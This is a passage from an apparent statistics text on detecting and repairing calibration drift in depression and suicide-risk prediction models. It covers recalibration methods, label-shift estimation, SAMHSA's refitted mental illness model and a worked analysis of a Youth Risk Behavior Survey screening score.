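Leaving the model unchanged makes sense if the service uses only the ranking, or if the error is too small to measure well. In the invented test on 1,000 young adults, the estimated constant of 0.57 had a standard error of about 0.10. If the true error had been only 0.05, correcting it with an estimate that is typically off by 0.10 would usually have made the model worse. A correction generally helps only when the true error is larger than the estimate's standard error.

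Intercept recalibration adds the calibration intercept from the test to everyone's log odds. The precision of that intercept depends mostly on the number of cases. At a prevalence of 13 percent, its standard error is about 0.11 with 100 cases and about 0.08 with 200.

This repair fails when risk has changed for some people and not for others. In the earlier example of a relation shift, the true risks became 20 percent with the risk factor and 11.4 percent without it, but intercept recalibration would give 31 and 8.6 percent.

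Adding a slope fixes this example completely. The team fits a logistic regression with L as its only predictor and gets

new log odds = −0.795 + 0.426 × L

which gives 20 and 11.4 percent. The negative constant does not mean that the old model overestimated risk. Multiplying L by 0.426 moves every prediction towards 50 percent, and the constant brings them back down.

The fit is exact only because the model has a single predictor. In a larger model, the slope multiplies every coefficient by the same number. No single number could have repaired the Chicago arrest model, because the coefficient for being male barely changed between cohorts while the coefficient for having an immigrant caregiver changed sign. The slope is also harder to estimate than the constant. In the 1,000-person test its standard error was about 0.17, so an estimate of 0.85 would be weak evidence that the slope needed changing.

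### Separate constants by sex or age

Depression rose more among women than men, so a model may need a different constant for each. To match the rise that Twenge and colleagues found between the 1982 and 1999 birth cohorts, the constant would have to increase by 0.61 for women and 0.27 for men.

A small test can't measure the difference between the sexes well. With 500 women and 500 men, the difference of 0.34 has a standard error of about 0.21, so it would not be significant in many such tests. A team with so little data can take the difference from a large national survey and use its own data only for the overall level. This is safe only if the survey and the model define depression in the same way.

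Separate constants for age groups work the same way, but they go out of date if the raised risk follows people as they get older. If a team raises the constant only for ages 18 to 25, a woman's predicted risk will drop on her 26th birthday, although nothing else about her has changed. A correction that varies smoothly with age avoids the sudden drop, but it still has to shift to older ages over time if the raised risk stays with particular birth cohorts.

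### Refitting some or all of the coefficients

Full refitting discards what the old data showed about each predictor. A compromise is to estimate new coefficients but penalise them for moving away from the old ones. The team chooses the coefficients that minimise

−(log likelihood of the new outcomes) + λ × sum of (new coefficient − old coefficient)²

The log likelihood measures how well the coefficients fit the new data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to zero gives a full refit. A very large λ keeps the old coefficients and lets only the unpenalized constant change, which is intercept recalibration. Teams usually choose λ by fitting the model with several values on part of the data and testing each fit on the rest.

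In the invented four-predictor model, the coefficient for social isolation is 0.8. If new data on 1,000 people give an estimate of 1.3, with a standard error of 0.26, and the team expects coefficients to drift by about 0.2 between cohorts, the penalised estimate is about 0.99. If the 1.3 came from 10,000 people, the penalised estimate would be 1.23, because the new data would get more weight.

The penalty makes predictions worse when a relation has really reversed. The Chicago coefficient for an immigrant caregiver went from −0.50 to 0.45. Weighting the old and new values equally would give a coefficient of about −0.03, so the repaired model would treat the caregiver's background as nearly irrelevant when it now signalled a higher risk.

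Full refitting allows every relation to change, but it also fits chance patterns in the new sample. A common approximation for the calibration slope that a refitted model will have on new people is

expected slope = 1 − number of coefficients ÷ χ²

where χ² measures how much the predictors improve the fit over a model with only a constant. In the four-predictor example, refitting on 1,000 people would give an expected slope of about 0.90, and refitting on 300 people about 0.73. With 300 people, the repair would probably leave the predictions clearly too extreme.

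If the original records still exist, the team can pool them with the new ones and give each period its own constant. The old data then help estimate the coefficients without affecting today's baseline risk. This assumes that the coefficients are the same in both periods, though the team can let them differ for a few predictors, such as sex.

### Adding predictors

Adding a predictor can help if depression rose because of something the old model left out. Suppose isolation has become more common but the risk associated with it hasn't changed. Adding isolation to the model lets its predictions reflect changes in how common isolation is, so the constant doesn't have to be updated each time. Older records usually lack the new predictor, so its coefficient has to be estimated entirely from recent data.

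An exposure that everyone in a cohort shares, such as growing up with smartphones, can't be added this way because it doesn't vary within the cohort. The calendar year can be used as a predictor instead, but the model's predictions then depend on a forecast of the trend. The log odds of depression at ages 18 to 25 rose by 0.545 between 2009 and 2017. Extending this trend in a straight line would have predicted a prevalence of about 21 percent in 2025, but SAMHSA's survey found 14.2 percent.

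### Choosing a repair and checking it

Closed testing is one procedure for choosing among the repairs. The team first fits the full refit and keeps the old model unless the refit describes the new outcomes significantly better. If it does, the team compares the full refit with intercept recalibration, then with the new intercept and slope, and stops at the simplest repair that the full refit doesn't significantly beat. With few cases, the procedure tends to result in a small repair, which is usually sensible. But it may also leave a badly wrong model unchanged because the sample is too small to show the problem.

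The team should test the repaired model on people whose data it did not use for the repair, whichever repair it chooses. Recalibration forces the calibration intercept to 0 and the slope to 1 in the repair sample, so those values don't show how well the model is calibrated for next year's users.

### Correcting the constant without new outcomes

Outcomes can take years to observe, but the answers of today's users are available immediately. The simplest approach is to match the model's average prediction to a survey. The team runs the old model on a representative group of current young people and finds the number a that, added to the model's constant, makes the average prediction equal the survey's prevalence. For the four-predictor model, if the predictors are as common as before, matching the 2025 rate of 14.2 percent means adding about 0.66. The predicted risk for the isolated woman with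 a past school failure then rises from 21 to 33 percent.

Anchoring needs only the current survey rate, so the 2020 break in the NSDUH series doesn't affect it. But it works only if the survey respondents resemble the people the service scores. A clinic's patients are much more likely to be depressed than the general population, so anchoring their predictions to a household survey would make the predictions far too low.

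Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) showed how to estimate the new prevalence from the model's own outputs, without a survey. Their procedure starts from the old prevalence and repeats two steps:

1. Correct everyone's prediction for the current estimate of prevalence, using the odds formula from Bayes' rule.
2. Take the average of the corrected predictions as the new estimate.

In the earlier example of a prevalence shift with a single risk factor, the share of people with the factor rises from 20.7 to 22.4 percent, but the old model still predicts 20 percent for them and 5 percent for everyone else. Its average prediction is 8.4 percent. Adjusting the predictions to that prevalence and averaging again gives 8.6 percent, and after many more rounds the estimate settles at about 13.2 percent, the true rate.

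Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, reaches the same answer in one step and doesn't need a calibrated model. It needs only the shares of earlier cases and non-cases that the model flagged:

share flagged today = prevalence × share of cases flagged + (1 − prevalence) × share of non-cases flagged

A model that flags everyone with the factor would have flagged 51 percent of cases and 18 percent of non-cases in the old cohort. It would flag 22.4 percent of people today, so the prevalence today is (22.4 − 18) ÷ (51 − 18), or about 13 percent. The 51 and 18 percent figures should come from people whose data the developers did not use to fit the model, because a model separates cases from non-cases better in its training sample than in new people.

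*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* compared the two approaches on several datasets. Saerens and colleagues' procedure did better, as long as the researchers first calibrated the model on the old population.

Both estimates are imprecise when a model ranks people poorly. With 1,000 people, the estimate in this example has a standard error of 4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if the team had assessed the same people for depression. To match that precision from the outputs alone, the team would need about 14,000 people. With 1,000 people, the screen with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 has a standard error of about 2 points.

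### When the prevalence-shift assumption is false

Estimating prevalence from a model's outputs requires a prevalence shift, in which today's cases resemble earlier cases and today's non-cases resemble earlier non-cases. Anchoring to a survey works under a weaker assumption, that everyone's odds have changed by the same factor, which can be 1. After a pure predictor shift, the old model's average prediction already matches the survey, so anchoring correctly leaves the model unchanged.

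A false assumption sometimes produces an impossible result. After the earlier predictor shift, 54.7 percent of people have the risk factor, and black-box shift estimation gives a prevalence of 111 percent. The method assumes that the factor is as common among depressed people as it was before, at 51 percent, so even if everyone were depressed, only 51 percent would have it.

After the relation shift, the method still estimates the old prevalence of about 8 percent, because the share of people with the factor is still 20.7 percent. The true rate is 13.2 percent. The estimate looks reasonable, so only a comparison with an outside source, such as a survey, would expose the error. Anchoring to that survey would correct the average, but the predictions for people with and without the factor would still be wrong, as they are after intercept recalibration.

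Another check is to repeat the estimate with different cut-offs or predictors. If only the prevalence has changed, the estimates should be about the same, apart from sampling error. If the estimate is 9 percent from answers about sleep but 18 percent from answers about sadness, something else has changed, perhaps how willing people are to admit to sadness. But if people have become more open about every symptom, all the estimates may agree on a rate that is too high.

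### Models that predict several years ahead

A model that predicts depression over three years is hard to update promptly, because nobody who joined a study in the past two years has been followed for long enough. Temporal recalibration, which Booth, Riley and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the follow-up data collected from these people so far.

It applies to survival models, which estimate when an event happens as well as whether it does. A common form is

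hazard at time t = baseline hazard at time t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The hazard is the rate at which episodes begin among people who have not yet had one. The baseline hazard corresponds to the constant in a logistic regression, and the coefficients b show how much each predictor x raises or lowers the hazard.

The researchers first fit the whole model to all the data, old and new. They then keep the coefficients and re-estimate the baseline hazard using only follow-up from a recent window, such as 2024 and 2025. Someone who joined in 2022 contributes only their follow-up from those years. Data from people who joined recently are used to estimate risk in the first year after joining, and data from those who joined earlier are used for the second and third years.

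Suppose the full dataset gives a baseline risk, for people who have had no episode so far, of 4 percent in the first year, 5 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. The three-year risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.94, or 14.3 percent. If the recent window gives 3, 4 and 4.5 percent, the three-year risk is 11.1 percent. For someone with twice the baseline hazard, the predicted three-year risk falls from 26.5 to 20.9 percent.

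Booth and colleagues tested the method on colon cancer, where survival was improving. They fitted models to patients diagnosed between 1996 and 2005, then compared the predictions with the observed survival of patients diagnosed in 2006. The recalibrated model's predictions were closer than the standard model's. Fitting the whole model to only the recent window gave similarly up-to-date predictions, but the coefficients were less precise because they were estimated from less data.

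Temporal recalibration doesn't help if the coefficients have changed, and it works better for period effects than for cohort effects. If risk depends on birth year, the third-year figure comes from people born earlier than today's new users and may not apply to them. Researchers also need to know when each episode began. Hospital records give dates for recorded suicide attempts, but the Pelotas study checked for depression at a single interview at age 18 or 19, so researchers can't use those data to apply the method to the IDEA score.

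### How SAMHSA refitted its mental illness model

SAMHSA itself relies on a prediction model, and it replaced that model in 2026. NSDUH asks every respondent about symptoms of depression, so its rates of major depressive episodes are calculated directly from the answers. SAMHSA needs the model to estimate how many adults have any mental illness or a serious one, because a household survey can't have a clinician interview every participant. Clinicians interview a small share of participants, and SAMHSA fits a model that predicts their diagnoses from the survey answers, then applies it to all adults in the survey.

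The 5,000 clinical interviews for the old model took place between 2008 and 2012, 750 of them in 2008. The first version, which SAMHSA used from 2008 to 2011, relied on the Kessler-6 distress questions and a short scale of difficulty with everyday activities. It classified people as having serious mental illness if their predicted probability was above a cut point, and as having any mental illness if it was above a lower one. SAMHSA later revised the model using all 5,000 interviews.

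The revised model remained in use for the estimates up to 2024. A 20-year-old in the 2024 survey was about four when the training interviews began and eight when they ended. Between the last interview and the 2024 survey, depression became much more common at ages 18 to 25, and the American Psychiatric Association replaced the fourth edition of its diagnostic manual (DSM-IV) with the fifth (DSM-5).

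The new interviews were part of the Mental Illness Calibration Study in 2023 and 2024. SAMHSA's *2023 Mental Illness Calibration Study (MICS) OMB Addendum* (2022) set a target of 2,000 interviews a year, drawn from about 50,600 adult participants. Clinicians were to hold an hour-long diagnostic interview by phone or video within four weeks of the survey. Only people who had taken the survey in English were eligible, and SAMHSA expected them to make up about 97 percent of adults.

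The sampling plan is useful for smaller teams too. SAMHSA grouped people by their distress and impairment scores and chose more from the groups in which the diagnosis was hardest to predict. Each person's chance of selection was proportional to the standard deviation of the diagnosis (1 for ill, 0 for not) in their group. This is 0.50 in a group where half the people are ill and 0.14 in a group where 2 percent are, so people in the first group would be about 3.6 times as likely to get an interview. The analysis must then weight the interviews to correct for the uneven selection. A school that can afford only 200 clinical interviews would learn more by choosing students this way than at random.

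SAMHSA applied the new model to every survey from 2021 to 2025, so the old and new estimates can be compared directly for the same people. The new figures in the table below, for ages 18 to 25, come from SAMHSA's *2025 NSDUH Detailed Tables*.

| Year | Serious mental illness, old model (%) | Serious mental illness, new model (%) | Any mental illness, old model (%) | Any mental illness, new model (%) |
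|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 34.5 | 33.2 |
| 2022 | 11.6 | 17.6 | 36.2 | 35.2 |
| 2023 | 10.3 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 32.7 |
| 2024 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
| 2025 | – | 12.1 | – | 28.6 |

The estimate of serious mental illness rose by half for 2024, while the estimate of any mental illness fell slightly. If SAMHSA had changed only the model's constant and kept the same cut points, both estimates would have moved in the same direction.

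The two models give similar declines in serious mental illness between 2021 and 2024, of 2.6 and 2.7 percentage points. From 2024 to 2025, the rate fell by 2 points in the consistent series, but comparing the 9.4 percent that SAMHSA first published for 2024 with the new 12.1 percent for 2025 gives a rise of 2.7 points.

### The manual or the newer sample

The manual and the sample changed at the same time, so the published estimates can't separate their effects, and SAMHSA's release notes and tables don't either. The fifth edition dropped the rating scale of overall functioning that clinicians had used with the fourth, which may be one reason the estimate of serious illness moved so much more than the estimate of any illness. SAMHSA's *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* had already listed the prediction model among the parts of NSDUH that the new manual could affect.

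Comparing age groups gives a rough limit on how much of the change was specific to young adults. At ages 26 to 49, the new model raised the estimate of serious illness for 2024 from 7.5 to 10.3 percent, a 37 percent increase. The same relative increase at ages 18 to 25 would have raised the estimate from 9.4 to 12.9 percent, but the new model's estimate was 14.1 percent. So about three quarters of the increase among young adults matches the relative increase among older adults. The remaining quarter might reflect a change in how young people's answers relate to illness. In the other years, this remainder was between a tenth and a third of the increase.

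These shares still don't show how much was due to the manual. A new definition of serious illness could affect young adults more than older ones, and the relation between answers and illness could have changed at every age since 2012. To separate these effects, SAMHSA could use both editions of the manual to diagnose the people interviewed in 2023 and 2024, then fit a model to each set of diagnoses. The difference between the two models would be the effect of the manual. The difference between the old model and the new one fitted to DSM-IV diagnoses would be the effect of the newer sample and interviewing methods.

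Because the new interviews began in 2023, the estimates for 2021 and 2022 are accurate only if the same answers meant the same thing in those years as they did from 2023 on. SAMHSA did not extend the new series to years before 2021, so there is no consistent series of these estimates across the 2010s.

### When to repair

Some events call for an immediate check, such as a new coding rule, a reworded question, a new definition of the outcome or a move from clinics to schools. Otherwise, the yearly NSDUH release is a convenient time to check the model. Guan and colleagues describe two kinds of monitoring that can run in between. If outcomes are available, the team compares the model's current performance with a baseline and acts when performance falls by more than a set amount. If they aren't, the team compares recent predictions with earlier ones.

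Monitoring outcomes is much more informative than monitoring predictions, provided the team checks calibration. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the models' ability to rank patients by risk stayed stable while their calibration worsened. Monitoring predictions alone can miss a large rise in prevalence, because a weak model's average prediction hardly changes.

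A team should decide in advance how much calibration error it will accept before correcting a model. For a service that acts at a predicted risk of 15 percent, 0.2 in log odds is a reasonable limit, because with that error the true risk at the threshold would be 12.6 or 17.7 percent. Suppose a team had calibrated a model to the adolescent rate of 20.8 percent in 2021. The log odds of the survey rate were below their 2021 level by 0.08 in 2022, 0.17 in 2023 and 0.37 in 2024, so the team would have corrected the model only after the 2024 results.

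The team also has to allow for chance when it checks outcomes. If the model predicts 100 cases, the observed-to-expected ratio will usually fall between about 0.82 and 1.18 even if its predicted risks are correct.

Refitting a model every year can make it worse. Between 2009 and 2017, the log odds of depression at ages 18 to 25 rose by an average of 0.07 a year. A constant estimated from 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.10, so re-estimating it each year would typically have added an error larger than one year's change. After two years the change would have reached 0.14, enough to make an update worthwhile. Since 2022 the rate has fallen about twice as fast as it rose, so yearly updates to the constant would have made more sense. A yearly full refit is harder to justify with samples of this size, because it adds noise to every coefficient. The coefficient for isolation has a standard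 error of 0.26, large enough for sampling error alone to change a person's prediction noticeably from one year to the next.

Large health systems can refit their models more often. Even so, the Boston suicide models lost only about 5 percent of their useful ranking ability in two years. Guan and colleagues also cite a study of 1.83 million Maryland hospital records in which models predicting deaths in hospital remained effective for more than a year after training.

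A correction made when depression rates peak goes out of date quickly. A model recalibrated to the 2022 young adult rate of 20.1 percent would predict about 142 cases for every 100 actual cases in 2025, if its predictors had stayed as common as before. A model still using the 2009 rate would predict about 57. In log odds, the recalibrated model is now 0.42 too high and the original is 0.63 too low, so the outdated correction is still closer than no correction. But because the recalibrated model now predicts too many cases, its errors lead to unnecessary appointments instead of missed cases.

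Averaging several years of survey data reduces sampling noise but makes estimates slower to reflect real changes. The average rate for ages 18 to 25 over 2022 to 2024 was about 17.8 percent, compared with 14.2 percent in 2025. When rates are changing quickly, the latest year is usually the better choice for a broad age group in a national survey this large.

The documentation for each repaired model should state the year, source and prevalence used to set its constant. The team should also keep the original coefficients and start each new correction from them. Otherwise someone may apply the published 2009–2017 adjustment to a model that a colleague has already updated, raising everyone's predicted odds twice.

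## A worked case: one adolescent screening score checked and repaired from 2015 to 2023

Ma and colleagues applied most of the steps described so far to a single score. They built it from the 2015 Youth Risk Behavior Survey (YRBS), tested it unchanged on the next four surveys, identified the sources of its errors and compared ways of repairing it. The outcome was a suicide attempt, so the method applies to depression but the sizes of the errors don't.

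### How they built the score

The five surveys sampled 81,401 students in grades 9 to 12. Ma and colleagues kept the 68,682 who answered the question about suicide attempts. Of these, 6,855 reported at least one attempt in the past 12 months.

The score uses 14 questions that kept the same meaning in every survey. They cover the student's grade, missing school for fear of danger, weapon threats, fights, forced sex, bullying at school and online, persistent sadness, cigarettes, vaping, alcohol, marijuana, physical activity and sleep. Ma and colleagues left out suicidal thoughts and plans because those questions come close to measuring the outcome. They also left out sex, ethnicity and sexual identity. If a student skipped a question, the score treated "missing" as an answer with its own coefficient.

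The model is a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. Ma and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using only the 2015 data, then froze the model.

### Results without any update

The average predictions in the table below are calculated from the published observed-to-expected ratios. The 2015 intercept, slope and AUROC come from students whose data were not used to fit the model.

| Survey | Reported an attempt (%) | Average prediction (%) | Calibration intercept (95% interval) | Calibration slope | AUROC |
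|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8.6 | 8.6 | −0.033 (−0.140 to 0.071) | 0.967 | 0.859 |
| 2017 | 7.4 | 8.9 | −0.266 (−0.415 to −0.143) | 0.996 | 0.860 |
| 2019 | 8.9 | 9.7 | −0.115 (−0.221 to −0.015) | 0.993 | 0.856 |
| 2021 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 0.030 (−0.090 to 0.128) | 1.013 | 0.852 |
| 2023 | 9.5 | 10.5 | −0.148 (−0.285 to −0.019) | 1.009 | 0.860 |

The score ranked students as well in 2023 as in 2015, and its predictions were spread correctly in every survey. But it overestimated risk in three of the four later surveys. In 2023, students with a predicted risk of 20 percent had an actual risk of about 17.7 percent.

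The unchanged model predicted too many attempts in 2019 and 2023, even though attempts were more common in those years than in 2015. A team that looked only at the survey totals for 2015 and 2023 would have added 0.11 to the constant instead of making the correct change of −0.148, and the overestimate would have grown from about 11 percent to about 19 percent.

### Splitting the change into parts

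Ma and colleagues divided the change in prevalence into a part due to students' answers and a part due to the risk that goes with those answers. The calculation for 2023 has three steps:

1. The frozen score gives the 2015 students an average risk of 8.56 percent and the 2023 students 10.48 percent. The difference, +1.92 percentage points, comes entirely from the answers, because the formula is the same.
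2. A new model of the same type, fitted to the 2023 students, gives them an average risk about 1.01 points lower than the frozen score does. This is the effect of changed relations between answers and attempts.
3. The remaining gap between the new model's average and the observed rate is about −0.01 points.

The parts add up to the actual change of +0.90 points. The other surveys give these results:

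| Percentage points since 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reported attempts | −1.19 | +0.34 | +1.61 | +0.90 |
| Due to predictors | +0.37 | +1.10 | +1.39 | +1.92 |
| Due to changed relations | −1.55 | −0.75 | +0.21 | −1.01 |

A predictor shift produces the first part, and a relation shift produces the second. A prevalence shift affects both, so it has no row of its own. The score's Brier score in 2015 implies that its average prediction was about 18 points higher among students with an attempt than among the rest. A pure prevalence shift of +0.90 points would therefore have added about 0.16 points through the predictors and 0.74 through the relations. The actual figures were very different, at +1.92 and −1.01.

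The 2021 result is close to a pure predictor shift, so the old score was still accurate that year. In 2023 students gave riskier answers than in 2015, but the odds of an attempt were about 14 percent lower for students who gave the same answers. The slope of 1.009 suggests that this drop was fairly even across low-risk and high-risk students, though individual coefficients could have moved in opposite directions without showing up in the slope.

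This kind of split, which economists call an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, depends on which group serves as the reference. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that switching the reference can reverse the conclusion, and that small samples and badly specified models are not the only causes. Ma and colleagues used the 2015 model as the reference. If the 2023 model differs from it mainly in the constant, as the slope suggests, using the 2023 model instead would give roughly +1.8 and −0.9 points, so the signs would probably stay the same.

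### The part played by sadness

CDC's *Youth Risk Behavior Survey Data Summary & Trends Report* (2024) shows how students' answers changed between 2015 and 2023. The share who had felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 30 to 40 percent, the share who missed school because they felt unsafe from 6 to 13 percent, and the share threatened or injured with a weapon at school from 6 to 9 percent. Drinking fell from 33 to 22 percent and marijuana use from 22 to 17 percent, and these declines would have lowered the predictions.

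Sadness probably mattered most. Trimble and Chandran (2021), in *Associations Between Sad Feelings and Suicide Behaviors*, found that students who reported it in 2019 had about nine times the odds of a suicide attempt, among both girls and boys, after adjustment for bullying, substance use and other factors. If sadness were the only predictor and had the same odds ratio in 2015, the risk would have been 21.6 percent for students who reported it and 3.0 percent for the others. The rise in sadness from 30 to 40 percent of students would then have raised the average prediction by about 1.9 percentage points. All 14 predictors together raised it by the same amount, so the changes in the others must have roughly cancelled out.

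This could be the effect of candour described earlier, in which a suicide model overestimates because more students admit to sadness. The 2019 and 2023 results fit that explanation. The 2021 result doesn't, because the score was accurate that year even though reported sadness was at its highest, 42 percent.

The 2017 result needs a different explanation, since sadness had hardly changed. Part of the explanation may be missing answers to the question about suicide attempts. In 2017, 28 percent of sampled students gave no usable answer to that question, compared with 20 percent in 2015. If those students were twice as likely as the rest to have attempted suicide, the extra missing answers would have lowered the reported rate from 8.6 to about 8.0 percent. The reported rate fell to 7.4 percent, so the extra missing answers could account for a little under half of the drop.

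A model without the sadness question might have predicted too few attempts instead. If changes in the remaining predictors had cancelled out, its average prediction would have stayed near 8.6 percent, and there would have been about 119 attempts for every 100 it predicted in 2021 and about 110 in 2023. The actual errors might have been smaller, because related predictors that also became more common, such as missing school, would have taken on some of the weight of sadness. Such a model would also rank students less well by risk. Sadness alone gives an AUROC of about 0.75 in the calculation above, and Ding and Lei (2026), in *Investigating the role of mental health and lifestyle behaviours*, found it to be among the strongest predictors of suicidal behaviour in the 2021 survey.

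A depression score for teenagers who are still well has the same weakness, because it can't rely on current mood.

### Repairing the score with 250 to 4,000 students

Ma and colleagues then asked how many new outcomes a team needs for each kind of repair. From each later survey they drew samples of 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 students and used these students' answers about attempts to make the repairs. They chose the students without looking at the outcome, as a team collecting new data would have to. They used each sample to try intercept recalibration, a new intercept and slope, and a full refit with the same 14 predictors. They tested each result on students from other sampling areas, which are mostly counties or groups of counties, and repeated the procedure 50 times.

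They called a score closely calibrated if its calibration intercept was within 0.10 of zero and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. They set this rule in advance, but it has no clinical basis.

Refitting on 250 students lowered the median AUROC by 0.036 to 0.043 compared with the frozen score and worsened the Brier score in all four surveys. The samples contained a median of only 19 to 27 attempts, while the model has about 30 coefficients, counting those for each "missing" category. Intercept recalibration did better than refitting on both measures in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Refitting with other penalty strengths did not fix the problem.

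The table below gives the share of repetitions that met the rule with 1,000 students.

| Survey | Median attempts in the sample | Intercept only (%) | Intercept and slope (%) | Full refit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 79 | 88 | 84 | 22 |
| 2019 | 101 | 80 | 76 | 54 |
| 2021 | 114 | 84 | 72 | 68 |
| 2023 | 103 | 76 | 66 | 70 |

With 2,000 students, intercept recalibration met the rule in 92 to 100 percent of repetitions, and with 4,000 in 98 to 100 percent.

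These success rates probably overstate how often a single update would succeed. In each repetition, Ma and colleagues divided the survey into five parts and updated the score separately for each, using a new sample of the stated size each time. They then measured calibration on all five parts together, so errors in the five constants partly cancelled. The pooling also explains why the median AUROC after intercept recalibration was 0.001 to 0.002 below the frozen score's. Adding the same constant for every student can't change their ranking, but students in different parts received different constants.

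Because of the survey weights, a sample of 1,000 students carried only as much information as about 380 to 640 equally weighted ones. A constant estimated from one such sample would have a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 and would fall within 0.10 of the right value less than half the time. With 2,000 students, it would do so about 60 percent of the time. The comparison between methods should still hold, because all of them benefited from the pooling. But a single update with 1,000 students would have reliably improved the score only in 2017, when its error was 0.266.

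Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test a refit that pulled the coefficients towards their 2015 values. The refit they tested pulled the coefficients towards zero, discarding what the 2015 data had shown. Pulling them towards the 2015 values would have started from a score that already ranked students well, and it might have done much better with few cases.

### Newer models and unnecessary updates

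A model trained on the previous survey was not reliably better calibrated than the 2015 model. Its calibration intercept was closer to zero in 2019 (0.044 versus −0.115), further from zero in 2021 (0.134 versus 0.030) and about the same in 2023 (−0.157 versus −0.148).

The simplest repair can also make the score worse if it arrives one survey late. Suppose a team had reset the constant to match each survey and used that value until the next. Its error would have been 0.151 in 2019 (−0.115 + 0.266), 0.145 in 2021 and −0.178 in 2023. Leaving the 2015 constant alone would have given a smaller error in all three years, because the error kept changing direction. When a rate moves steadily one way, as depression did in the 2010s, a late correction is still better than none.

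Updating a score that is already accurate mostly adds noise. The frozen score met the closeness rule in 2021. It failed the rule in 16 percent of repetitions after intercept recalibration with 1,000 students, and in 32 percent after a full refit.

Larger studies of suicide models in health records, which Ma and colleagues summarise, also differ on how much updating a model needs. Simon and colleagues found that ranking and calibration stayed stable over about 13.1 million later visits, and that rebuilding the model every year brought no consistent gain. Walsh and colleagues followed 115,905 predictions and found that the model was miscalibrated early on, which a simple recalibration corrected.

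### Limits of the test

The score estimates the chance that a student has already attempted suicide, so it is not a forecast. According to the question wording in *Mental Health and Suicide Risk Among High School Students and Protective Factors* (Verlenden, Fodeman and colleagues, 2024), sadness and attempts both refer to the past 12 months, so a student's sadness could have followed the attempt. The questions about alcohol and vaping cover the past 30 days, which for many students is after the attempt. A model that had to predict next year's attempts from this year's answers would probably rank students less well, and its calibration could change differently over time.

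The outcome is also measured by a single question about a sensitive event. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* compared such a question with people's written accounts, in a sample where more than a third said they had attempted suicide. Of those who said yes, 10.7 percent had not made an attempt. Fewer than one in ten high school students report an attempt, so the share of yes answers that are mistaken could be larger among them, because a larger proportion have made no attempt and could answer yes by mistake.

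Students who don't answer may differ from those who do. *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response* found that 4.8 percent of teenagers who had not completed a self-harm questionnaire at 16 had been admitted to hospital for a mental health problem, against 2.1 percent of those who had. Missing answers about attempts became much rarer between 2015 and 2023. If the students who didn't answer were at higher risk, the 2015 data understated how common attempts were. A score fitted to answers from every student would then probably have predicted higher risks and overestimated attempts in 2023 by more than the actual score did.

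The move from paper to tablets in 2023 could also have changed the predictors. Brener, Mpofu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Overview and Methods for the Youth Risk Behavior Surveillance System* that the tablet skips questions about current smoking for students who say they have never smoked, and records them as not smoking. Students also typically finished in 25 minutes instead of a full 45-minute class, so more of them probably reached the questions near the end. One of these asks about sleep, and about a fifth of students left it unanswered in 2021, according to Ding and Lei. Because the score has a coefficient for "missing", fewer missing answers would change its predictions even if students behaved as before.

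Ma and colleagues did not check calibration by sex, although the surveys record it. *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among High School Students* reports that suicide attempts rose among girls between 2019 and 2021 and did not change among boys. In 2023, 12.6 percent of girls and 6.4 percent of boys reported an attempt. The calculation based on sadness alone would predict 12.8 percent for girls and 8.1 percent for boys, so nearly all of its overestimate is for boys. The full score could behave differently, but an overall intercept of −0.148 may well combine a small error for one sex with a large one for the other.

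Suicide attempts were also a milder test of the score than depression would have been, because their log odds rose by only 0.11 between 2015 and 2023, while those of depression at ages 18 to 25 rose by 0.545 between 2009 and 2017. *Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors Among High School Students* gives an attempt rate of 6.3 percent for 2009, so about 2.3 points of the 3.2-point rise from 2009 to 2023 came before the study began in 2015. A score left unchanged since 2009 would have been applied across a larger rise, and it might have predicted too few attempts instead of too many.
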